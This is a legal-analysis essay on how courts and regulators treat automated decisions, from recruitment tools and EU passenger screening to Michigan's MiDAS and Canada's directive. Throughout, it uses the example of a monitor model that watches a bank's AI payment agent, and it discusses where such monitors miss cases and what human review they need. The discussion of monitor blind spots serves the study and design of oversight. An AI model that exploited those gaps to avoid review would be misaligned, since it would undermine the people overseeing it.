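The ICO learned how organisations apply the test in practice by talking to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It published the results on the same day as the draft guidance. Inside Privacy reports that many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement and that the tools were in practice making decisions with serious effects on candidates.

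Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* adds that the human review employers claimed to carry out was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. The evidence comes from thirty-odd volunteers, so it cannot show how common the problem is across all employers, but it does show that an organisation can sincerely believe its staff are making the decisions when they are not. This is a good reason to look at what a bank's clerks do before accepting the bank's description of its own monitor.

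Organisations also have a motive to describe their tools in this way. A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the special rules, so an employer that puts a person at the end of the process no longer owes candidates the safeguards those rules require. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes criticism that the UK's 2025 reform encourages token involvement for this reason. The incentive may be stronger in the EU, where a company that admits to automating a decision must also find an exception to the prohibition.

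### People sorted out before the review

Careful human review can still miss most of the people a process affects. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) analyse "multi-stage profiling", where automated sorting and human review follow one another. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. Software rejects 900, and recruiters carefully read the remaining 100 before hiring five people. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose everyone it hired, but no human read the 900 applications that the software rejected.

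Binns and Veale call a process selective automation when it has plenty of human input overall but some people's cases get none. A court should therefore look at how each person's case was handled, not at the average amount of review. The ICO's draft supports this by requiring a reviewer to meet its criteria for every decision about a person.

A monitoring chain can easily produce the same result. Suppose a second model checks the bank's 100 flagged payments. It holds the 60 it classifies as clear fraud and sends the 40 doubtful ones to a clerk. This saves the clerk time, but nobody reviews the 60 payments under the strongest suspicion. If the model is wrong about one of them, nobody finds out until the supplier complains.

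Early automation can also limit what a reviewer can do for the people who reach one. A recruiter can only choose from the candidates on the shortlist. A clerk who opens the supplier's case on Thursday is too late to stop her missing a rent payment on Wednesday. Binns and Veale therefore warn against concentrating on the final step, and they find it unclear where in such a sequence the law should locate "the decision". Two years later, SCHUFA partly answered that question, for scores that largely determine what happens next.

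Canada tries to avoid some of these problems when sorting visitor visa applications by automating only favourable results. Software can find an applicant eligible, but only an immigration officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes how the government cited this feature in its own assessment to justify rating the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". That rating is a little too low, because applicants whom the software doesn't find eligible may face a longer wait or closer scrutiny.

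The Canadian officers do not learn the sorting rules or the software's analysis of the case. This keeps the machine from swaying them, but it is hard to reconcile with the ICO's demand that reviewers understand the system's logic and outputs. A bank could address both concerns by having the clerk judge the invoice before looking at the monitor's score. That would take longer than reading the score and clicking, and the bank may not have enough clerks to do it for every flag.

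### Sessions that nobody flags

A monitor also sorts a session when it gives it a low score. The agent carries on, any payment goes out, and usually no person considers whether that was right. In Anthropic's 2026 transcript search, the first scan set aside roughly 98 per cent of the material, and nearly all of it was never assessed again.

Letting a payment through is as much a decision, in the ordinary sense, as stopping it. The ICO's draft definition also covers it, because it includes any outcome of an analysis that may influence what someone does next. But Article 22 will seldom apply, because when the monitor clears a genuine invoice, the supplier is paid on time and has nothing to contest.

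Clearing a forged invoice is different because an automated assessment of data about the supplier can harm her. If a fraudster puts a new account number under her name and the monitor does not flag it, the money goes to the fraudster. The bank will normally still owe her the money, but she may wait weeks for it while they sort out what happened. The bank could not have known at the time that this particular clearance would harm her.

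Binns and Veale ask whether a decision is significant because of the effects it could have or only because of those it does have. If possible effects are enough, every cleared payment to a living person might need the safeguards, and the bank would have to offer human review to thousands of people who are happy with the result. If only actual effects count, the bank cannot tell in advance which cases the law covers. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all similar decisions unless they can confidently separate the people who will be seriously affected. That works for account freezes, where everyone in the group has at least had a freeze, but a regulator seems unlikely to demand it for every payment that goes through normally.

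The supplier's better claim is probably for the debt itself, and anyone else who loses money through a missed fraud would have to rely on contract or negligence law. These rules apply equally whether a human or a machine let the payment through. They do not help people who never discover that the monitor missed something.

The bank has its own reason to check the cases its monitor clears, because even a competent, careful clerk who reads only flagged payments can correct false positives but will never see a false negative. Someone has to read a sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag, as German tax law already requires officials to do with randomly selected tax returns.

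## What have European courts required of automated mass screening?

SCHUFA scored people who had some dealing with a lender. Governments screen much larger groups, such as everyone who boards a flight or uses a phone network, and nearly all of them have done nothing to attract attention. Software picks out a few people, and officials then decide whether to act. A monitor model similarly reads everything an agent does and flags a small part of it.

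Two European courts have ruled on automated mass screening. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg tests laws against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Their cases concern what states do or require others to do, so the judgments apply mostly by analogy to a bank that chooses to monitor its payment agent. However, the GDPR does bind the bank, and courts interpret it in light of the Charter.

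### Air passengers

In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send Canada the booking record of every passenger flying there from the EU, including itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before the plane landed, Canadian software would compare these records with databases and with models of suspicious travel. The European Parliament asked whether the agreement was lawful. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) ruled that the EU could not conclude it as drafted.

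The Court nevertheless accepted that Canada could scan everyone. The scan was meant to find dangerous people the authorities did not yet know about, and exempting any group of passengers would have given those people a way to avoid it. Everyone entering Canada also has to pass border control, and the Court regarded the scan as part of that.

The Court was stricter about acting on the results. The software was bound to make mistakes because it relied on unverified data and general models, as the French government and the European Commission conceded at the hearing. The Court therefore required an individual re-examination "by non-automated means" of every positive result before Canada took any measure against a passenger. The draft agreement barred seriously adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Court interpreted that clause as requiring the human check. Even with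 that check, the Court also wanted the models to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.

In October 2020 the Court applied the same rule to intelligence work, in a case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others. French law allowed automated searches of all phone and internet users' connection data (who contacted whom, when and from where) for signs of terrorism. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a 2024 speech about the Court's judgments, explains that the Court considered this a particularly serious interference with private life. A state may run such searches only for a limited time, while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision to start them. Someone must re-examine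 each positive result before the authorities take any measure that harms the person identified.

The judge decides whether to approve the search, knowing nothing about the people it will pick out. The analyst can then clear individual people but has no say in whether the search should be running.

### Five wrong out of six

The EU set up its own passenger system by a directive in 2016. Airlines send booking records for all flights into and out of the EU to a national office called the passenger information unit. The unit's software compares them with databases and set criteria, and a positive result is called a "hit". An official reviews each hit and passes it to the police or another authority only if the review confirms it.

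A Belgian human-rights group challenged the Belgian law that put this directive into effect. In the resulting judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

The error figures in the judgment come from a European Commission review. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people the software flagged were wrong hits, so its precision was at most about 17 per cent.

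The software could still have been right about most passengers. Suppose the police would want to examine 100 out of a million passengers, and the software flags 300 people, including 50 of those 100. Five in six flags are wrong, but the software has wrongly flagged only 250 of the other 999,900 passengers, or about one in 4,000. It has also missed half the people the police would want to examine. Like any precision figure, the Commission's doesn't count the people the software missed and is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgment.

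The Court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial". It held that they limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since the screening had already found some passengers who posed a risk. It added, however, that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human verification working properly. If reviewers pass on everything the software flags, five out of six people they report to the police are false positives, and much of the Court's reason for allowing the scan no longer holds.

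### Criteria fixed in advance

The directive lets the units check passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded from this word that they may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned more broadly that if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the official cannot review the hit properly and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court, for instance as discriminatory.

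Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, describes the result as a de facto ban on machine learning. It may be narrower than that. Many models stop learning before anyone uses them, and their parameters change only when the developer releases a new version. Until then, such a model applies the same criteria to every passenger, and those criteria might count as "pre-determined" if a person approves each version. The Court's concern about opacity would still apply. Monitors built on language models are usually fixed but opaque. The operator can write the monitor's instructions in advance but can't list everything that will lead it to give a high score.

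The ruling also interprets one word in one directive, so it does not outlaw learned models in general. Eighteen months later, in *SCHUFA*, the same Court considered a statistical credit score and did not suggest that such scores were unlawful in themselves. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, it required an explanation but did not require a simpler method.

Privacy Laws & Business (2025) describes two later cases about opaque software that were pending before the EU Court of Justice in October 2025. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a national court asked whether mobile phone customers can demand an intelligible explanation of the algorithm used to produce their invoices. *Rowicz* concerns whether a Polish court can count as independent and impartial if software assigns cases to its judges and nobody can inspect the source code or verify how the program works.

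The passenger criteria also may not rest on ethnic origin, religion, health or similar characteristics, and neutrally worded criteria may not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must take exonerating circumstances into account as well as incriminating ones. A fraud monitor would fail this requirement if it counted a new account number against the supplier but ignored her letter announcing the change. The units must also review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false positives.

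The Court also limited the databases the software may search to lists of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. Otherwise the units could search all the data the security services hold and build a detailed profile of someone merely because she had booked a flight.

### What the reviewer has to do

Opinion 1/15 required a human check without explaining how to carry one out. *Ligue des droits humains* is much more specific. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units must have enough staff and equipment. They may forward a hit only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and must hold it back if they have reason to believe that the software's results are discriminatory. They must also keep records of both the automated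 analysis and the human review, so that others can check whether each was lawful.

If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such rule. The requirement of "non-automated means" also limits the use of a second model. A second model could probably dismiss some hits, since that harms nobody on the list, but a person would still have to look at every hit it confirmed.

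During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not show the passenger the criteria or the program, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and the operation of the program. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

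In an older case, *Commission v Spain* (2006), officials made the decision themselves but followed a database. Spain refused entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database. The alerts gave no reasons. According to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, the Court held that Spain should first have checked whether the two posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, and that Germany should have supplied the information needed to do so. A clerk who stops a payment because an outside company's monitor flagged it without explanation is in much the same position as the Spanish officials.

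### Upload filters

The Court has not required human review before every automated measure. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Platforms with many uploads can do this only with automatic filters. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. Poland asked the Court to annul the rule, arguing that filters would block lawful material or delay it until it was no longer of interest.

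In April 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Poland's challenge to copyright filtering of uploads in *Poland v Parliament and Council*. It agreed that the filtering restricts freedom of expression, but found the safeguards sufficient. Platforms must ensure that lawful uploads are not blocked, whereas they need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also don't have to block an upload if they would need to make their own independent assessment of its content to find it unlawful. This should prevent filters from blocking most disputed parodies and quotations. If a filter blocks an upload, the user can complain, and the platform must have a person review the complaint without undue delay. The user can also go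 to an out-of-court body or to court.

Platforms cannot literally meet the duty never to block lawful content, because every filter makes some mistakes. The directive requires a complaints procedure, which would be unnecessary if filters made none. The sensible reading is that platforms may block content automatically only when it is clearly unlawful.

With upload filters, the human check comes after the block and only if someone complains, whereas in the passenger cases it comes before any measure is taken. The difference is defensible because a platform can usually restore a video a few days later, but the police cannot undo an arrest at the airport. The Court also expects greater accuracy from an automated system when no one checks its results first. A filter that was wrong five times out of six could hardly comply with a duty not to block lawful content. The supplier's payment falls somewhere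 between the two cases. The bank can release the money later, but that may be too late for her, as it may be for someone posting about yesterday's news.

The Court also attributed the restriction to the EU legislature, even though platforms do the filtering, because the restriction followed directly from the liability rules. Similar reasoning could apply to a bank that screens payments because a statute requires it to, but would be harder to apply to a bank that screens them for its own benefit.

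### Warnings and prosecutions

In a French copyright case, the Court set different safeguards for different stages of the same procedure. Rightholders' organisations collected the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) of people who appeared to be sharing files illegally. The public authority Hadopi then obtained the subscribers' names from their internet providers. It first sent a warning, then a sterner notice if the conduct continued, and could finally refer the case to a prosecutor. French law did not require a judge or other independent body to approve any of these steps. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, doubted that prior review was practical for so many requests.

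The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allows Hadopi, the French anti-piracy agency, to obtain suspected infringers' names and send warnings without prior review, provided that internet providers keep different kinds of data strictly apart so that officials cannot combine them into a picture of someone's private life. If the same person keeps infringing and officials want to link her name to the titles of the works, which could reveal a good deal about her tastes or opinions, a court or independent body must first review the case, and this review "cannot be entirely automated".

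According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, the Court required a natural person to do the review because the reviewer has to balance the fight against crime with the person's privacy. In the passenger cases, by contrast, a human was needed to catch the software's errors, so one could imagine software accurate enough to weaken the argument for human review. A more accurate detector of illegal file-sharing would not help show that prosecuting a particular subscriber justified the intrusion.

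The Court also required an independent body to test the system, including its reliability in detecting infringements, at regular intervals. Reviewers who see one file at a time can easily miss an error that affects a whole class of cases.

### Bulk interception

The Strasbourg court had already based its approach on stages. On 25 May 2021 its Grand Chamber ruled on two systems that intercept communications in bulk. *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* concerned British interception that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had exposed in 2013. In *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden*, a Swedish legal foundation challenged Sweden's signals intelligence.

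When police tap a named suspect's phone, the European Court of Human Rights expects the law to specify the offences and the categories of people who may be targets. Those requirements are poorly suited to bulk interception, which agencies often use to look for threats and people they don't yet know about. The Court therefore wrote a new test, which the headnote of *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* describes as a global assessment focused on "end-to-end safeguards" that account for the intrusion increasing with each stage of the process.

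| Stage | What happens | What the Court looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and first storage | The agency copies traffic from chosen cables and soon discards much of it | A body independent of the government approves the operation in advance, knowing its purpose and the cables involved |
| Searching | Software applies search terms, called selectors, to the stored material | The approval covers the types of selector, and someone in the agency separately approves any selector tied to an identifiable person |
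| Examination | Analysts read what the search has found | Clear rules govern what they may select and read, because the need for protection is now greatest |
| Keeping, using and sharing | The agency stores its findings, reports on them and may pass them on | The law limits storage and sets conditions for sharing |

The Court did not regard the first stage as a particularly significant interference with private life, because much of the material is quickly discarded and no analyst has looked at it. The interference grows as search terms narrow the material, and it is greatest when an analyst studies one person's messages. The operation must be independently authorised at the outset, supervised throughout, and open to independent review afterwards.

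To assess a whole system, the Court asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may authorise bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for granting authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions they must take when passing it to others;
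6. the limits on how long interception may last and how long they may keep the material, and when they must erase it;
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about a breach;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has.

A weakness under one heading can be offset by the rest of the system, but in the British case it was not. A government minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of selector, and selectors tied to particular people did not need prior approval. The Court thought well of the British commissioner who supervised interception and of the tribunal that heard complaints, but they could not make up for the safeguards missing at earlier stages. The Court unanimously found a violation of the right to private life, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release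 *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Voorhoof (2021) notes that the system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources, and that the UK had by then replaced the law.

Unlike Britain, Sweden required a special court to approve interception in advance. Sweden lost mainly because its safeguards at later stages were inadequate. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners. People who complained also could not get a reasoned decision from a body independent of those supervising the interception.

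The Court does not require agencies to notify the people whose messages they intercept, but a state that doesn't notify them must offer a remedy to anyone who suspects interception. This is a sensible way to allow for secrecy, but the remedy would be of little use to the supplier, who has no reason to suspect that a monitor exists.

Five of the seventeen judges thought that the British rules on obtaining intercepted material from foreign agencies also violated the Convention. *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021) objects only to this part of the judgment. The concern is serious because safeguards at the early stages achieve little if an agency can ask a partner for material that it would need approval to collect itself.

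### A correct match in the Moscow metro

*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) was the Strasbourg court's first judgment on facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester whom the authorities were prosecuting. Police found pictures of his journey on Telegram and identified him, apparently by facial recognition. A week later they arrested him in the metro, apparently using live facial recognition cameras. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

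Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the software, so no official record showed that they had used it. The Strasbourg court still accepted Glukhin's account, because he had no other way to prove it and the government did not clearly deny it. An operator that keeps no logs therefore cannot count on winning for lack of evidence.

The Court found violations of freedom of expression and of the right to private life. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, especially when police use it live, and found that Russian law set hardly any limits on when police could use it or who could approve its use. Better procedures would not have changed the outcome, because the Court held that using such intrusive technology to find and arrest a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

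The software identified Glukhin correctly, so an official who checked the match would have confirmed it, and the arrest would still have violated his rights.

### Checking each match or judging the whole system

The Luxembourg rule gives an individual the stronger argument. A passenger whom the police detain because of a hit that nobody reviewed can object on that ground alone, however well the rest of the system works. Under the Strasbourg test, a missing review is one weakness to weigh with the others. This difference is partly due to the facts of the cases. Analysts read the intercepted messages before anyone acted on them, so the Strasbourg court did not have to decide whether an agency may act on a search result that no person has seen. Its test should not be read as allowing this.

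Strasbourg's approach is better at finding faults that do not show up in any one file. An official who reviews a hit can find out that the software has confused two people with the same name, but she is unlikely to discover that the search terms are too broad, that colleagues keep the data for too long, or that the programme serves an improper purpose. The Court of Justice has moved in this direction with its rules on criteria, records and independent testing. It has also kept the individual check, which seems right because a system that works well on average may still have picked out the wrong passenger.

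### Do the courts allow too much?

Critics argue that both courts should forbid mass screening rather than regulate it. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that an error rate of five in six should itself have shown that the passenger system was unsuitable. It also doubts that any police database can meet the Court's requirement to be free of discrimination.

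The error rate alone does not justify the first objection, because the harm from a wrong hit depends on what happens next. If an official looks at a booking, sees that the name belongs to someone else and closes the file, the passenger loses some privacy but can still catch her flight. Five mistakes for every correct hit would be intolerable if armed police met her at the gate. The Court insists on an early human check so that officials catch most mistakes before passengers suffer more than a loss of privacy.

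EDRi's argument about the benefits of screening is stronger. The Court was satisfied that the screening had identified some passengers who posed a risk. It did not ask how many of them the police would have found anyway, or how many others the software had missed. Because the Court allows only "strictly necessary" interference, one might have expected it to ask for those figures.

The Court allows member states to screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, they must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have reasons for the choice. The main argument for scanning everyone is that a selective search can't find people whom nobody suspects, and that those people would learn to avoid it. This is convincing at a border, where everyone already expects a check, but the Court did not extend it to every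 journey.

The Hadopi judgment drew similar complaints. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) accuses the Court of considerably weakening its earlier case law and allowing mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes. According to eucrim, the Court reasoned that an IP address may be the only means of identifying an online infringer, so banning access could leave such offences systematically unpunished. That is a fair reason for allowing access. But the Court also relied on practicability to limit prior review to the last stage, which is more troubling because it favours an authority that screens too many people for anyone to review every case. An operator monitoring millions of AI agent sessions could use the same argument to limit review.

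The dispute in Strasbourg is over how much interception procedural safeguards can justify. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) observes that the Court no longer treats access to the data as a separate interference. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote in a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch* that the judgment had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The majority reasoned that bulk interception is vital for finding threats that agencies could not otherwise detect, and that strict procedures can control its abuse. Both governments lost their cases, but all eight criteria concern what the law lays down, so a state could satisfy them on paper while intercepting on a vast scale.

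Neither court has said what error rate would make a screening system unlawful. The closest precedent so far is the passenger system, which was upheld even though at least five in six of its hits were wrong, because the law required a person to review each hit.

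## What does administrative law require of an automated decision?

Most automated decisions by public bodies are more routine than border checks or secret interception. They set tax bills, cut care budgets or refuse benefits. Administrative law governs these decisions. It sets rules for how public bodies may use the powers that legislation gives them, and lets people ask a court to set aside a decision that breaks those rules.

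Administrative law binds the state, so it offers only an analogy for the bank that stopped the supplier's payment. It would apply directly if a tax office used an AI agent to pay refunds and the office's monitor model stopped one she was owed. Administrative law often protects companies as well as living people, so whether she had incorporated her business would matter less than under the GDPR.

### Someone with legal power must decide

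Legislation usually gives a public power to a particular office-holder. For example, a tax commissioner may have the power to cancel interest on a debt, but someone who only has access to the commissioner's computer does not. If software produces the result, a court may have to work out whether the office-holder made a decision.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that a tax official produced from a computer template. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. The official handling the request, a Mr Celantano, typed some details into the template, and the software produced a letter that accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described this figure as including interest. Celantano did not read the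 letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there.

Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. According to *‘It is a bad look’*, the tax office told him in May 2016 that it had issued the letter in error and gave him 14 days to pay about A$361,000 in interest.

He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not reverse that decision. All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, but two ruled against him because, in their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had never considered whether to cancel the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority, so the two judges held that the letter was not a decision.

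Justice Kerr, dissenting, observed that complex decisions made without any human mental process were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". He objected to letting officials avoid being bound by a letter sent in their own name because of what had been in their minds. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts this, citing a 2017 list of 29 provisions in Australian legislation that let computers decide on an official's behalf. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

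Kerr has the better argument, since the recipient of a letter can't know what its sender was thinking. The majority's test could also hurt someone rejected by software, because if nobody considered her case, there may be no "decision" for a court to review. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision" in Australia's main judicial review statute. A legislature can also avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as the decision of a named official, whom the person can then challenge even though nobody has considered her case.

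Private companies have less room for this defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about a discount. A bank whose agent confirms a payment that its monitor then stops is closer to the airline's position than to the tax office's.

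When a statute gives an official a choice, the official may not decide every case in advance by applying a rigid rule. Lawyers call doing so "fettering discretion". In *British Oxygen* (1971), a British ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the refusal because officials may adopt a policy as long as they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

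A tax office that stops every refund scoring above 0.8 on its monitor has adopted a policy of this kind. The cut-off is probably lawful if an official can release a stopped refund and would do so for a good reason, but probably unlawful if the software doesn't allow this. The rule does not apply to the bank, which can bind itself to a cut-off because it holds no public power that a statute requires it to use case by case.

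### Decisions that software may not take alone

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if legislation permits it and the decision leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion if it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to waive a late fee. It has a margin of judgment if it has some freedom in assessing whether those conditions are met, as examiners do when they mark a candidate's performance.

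The restriction is easy to defend for decisions at either extreme. Software can calculate a fee from a published table, but a person must decide when a statute tells an official to weigh hardship against the public interest. How section 35a applies to a monitor is less clear. Suspicion of fraud involves assessment, so a German authority could hardly use the section to let a monitor permanently refuse a refund. A temporary stop on the refund may not be an administrative act, because the term covers measures that settle someone's legal position, not steps towards settling it. In that case the section would not apply, however long the supplier waited.

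More specific legislation can also override the section. Germany's rules on social benefits, for example, permit a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Another provision of the Administrative Procedure Act may help people more. It requires an authority that uses automation to take account of relevant facts that a person reports and that the software would not pick up by itself.

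French law looks more closely at the software. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French legislation complies with the constitution, upheld a law that let public authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, explain its main features. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
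- She can appeal to the authority, which must then decide again without relying solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

The Council added that the authority must understand the software, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person's case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

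Like the EU Court of Justice's ruling on air passengers, this does not rule out a model that an authority approves and then keeps unchanged. But an authority would have difficulty complying if it rented a monitor from a company that replaced the underlying model overnight, because the authority would then be applying criteria it had never approved.

### A rule people can know and officials can correct

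Italian judges reached similar conclusions in a dispute about teachers. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry hired tens of thousands of teachers and used an algorithm to assign them to posts. Some had to move to provinces far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts that those teachers would have preferred. The ministry could not give them an intelligible reason.

In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found the procedure unlawful. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, subject to the ordinary standards for such rules. People must be able to learn who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches a result, and which data and priorities it uses. A judge must be able to review all of this.

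The court went further in December 2019, in another case about teachers' postings. Drawing partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, it required that a human be able to check an automated decision and either confirm or overturn it. It also prohibited algorithmic discrimination. It gave little weight to trade secrecy, holding that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power must accept the transparency that comes with it. The ruling is more permissive than the German statute in one respect, because it accepts automation for discretionary decisions as well as mechanical ones.

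Comparing an algorithm to a written rule works well for teachers' postings. A programmer can explain in plain Italian how the software ranks candidates and breaks ties, and a judge can check that explanation against the statute. The comparison works less well for a monitor built on a language model, because the instructions its operator could publish would not explain every score.

### Notice, reasons and a way to contest errors

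In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is required, and at a minimum people usually get notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Three cases show how automation can undermine all of these protections.

*K.W. v Armstrong* involved about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, whose care the state paid for through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When the state introduced a formula to set their budgets, many budgets fell sharply. The letters announcing the cuts did not explain them, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the letters inadequate and therefore upheld an order protecting people's budgets.

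Once the claimants' lawyers obtained the formula, they found that the state had built it from its own records after discarding most of them because of gaps and errors, and had not carried out the checks it had planned. In 2016 the district court held that the formula itself violated due process because it produced arbitrary results. A better letter would not have fixed the formula, and no one could have discovered its flaws while it stayed secret.

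The Houston school district scored teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, using software from the company SAS, which kept its method secret. The district relied on the scores when deciding whose contracts to end. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores even with limited access to the source code. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The judge thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from using secret scores for such decisions, not to make SAS reveal its method. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

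The same judge rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use. A district may rationally use an imperfect measure. Judges are reluctant to decide how much error is too much, but they are more willing to require that the person affected be able to check the result.

Michigan's unemployment agency did the most damage of the three. From October 2013 its software, MiDAS, compared claimants' statements with employers' records. It sometimes spread a claimant's wages evenly across a quarter, which made her appear to have worked in weeks when she was claiming benefits. If the records did not match, the software sent a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, the software recorded fraud, and the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency collected by taking wages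 and tax refunds.

The state later checked 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and 93 per cent were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found that about 85 per cent of some 40,000 such findings were wrong. Agency staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, of which about 44 per cent were wrong.

A precision of roughly 15 per cent is close to that of the EU's passenger screening, but Michigan usually penalised people without an official first confirming the hit. People could appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state took their money. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could sue the state for damages.

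Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake in its robodebt scheme, which averaged people's annual income over the year and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Huggins reports that a Senate committee found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage.

### Canada's four impact levels

These cases treat an automated decision as one event, but software may have sorted, scored or summarised a file several times before an official sees it. Hofmann (2021) argues that safeguards should depend on the phase of the procedure in which an authority uses the software. The Canadian government has tried to match safeguards to the seriousness of the outcome. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to rate a system's likely impact from I to IV before using it.

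The directive covers more than Article 22 does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered if it gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation, and its examples include software that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. A government therefore cannot avoid the directive by pointing out that its software does not make the final decision, which *When is a decision automated?* observes is often how governments answer criticism. Businesses count as clients, as do individuals.

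The Government of Canada revised the directive in June 2025. In the table below, the row on expert review follows the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which reflects the revision. The other rows follow the consultation draft in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in places.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
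|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none; brief and easy to reverse | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | High; hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | Very high; irreversible and permanent |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with independent reports |
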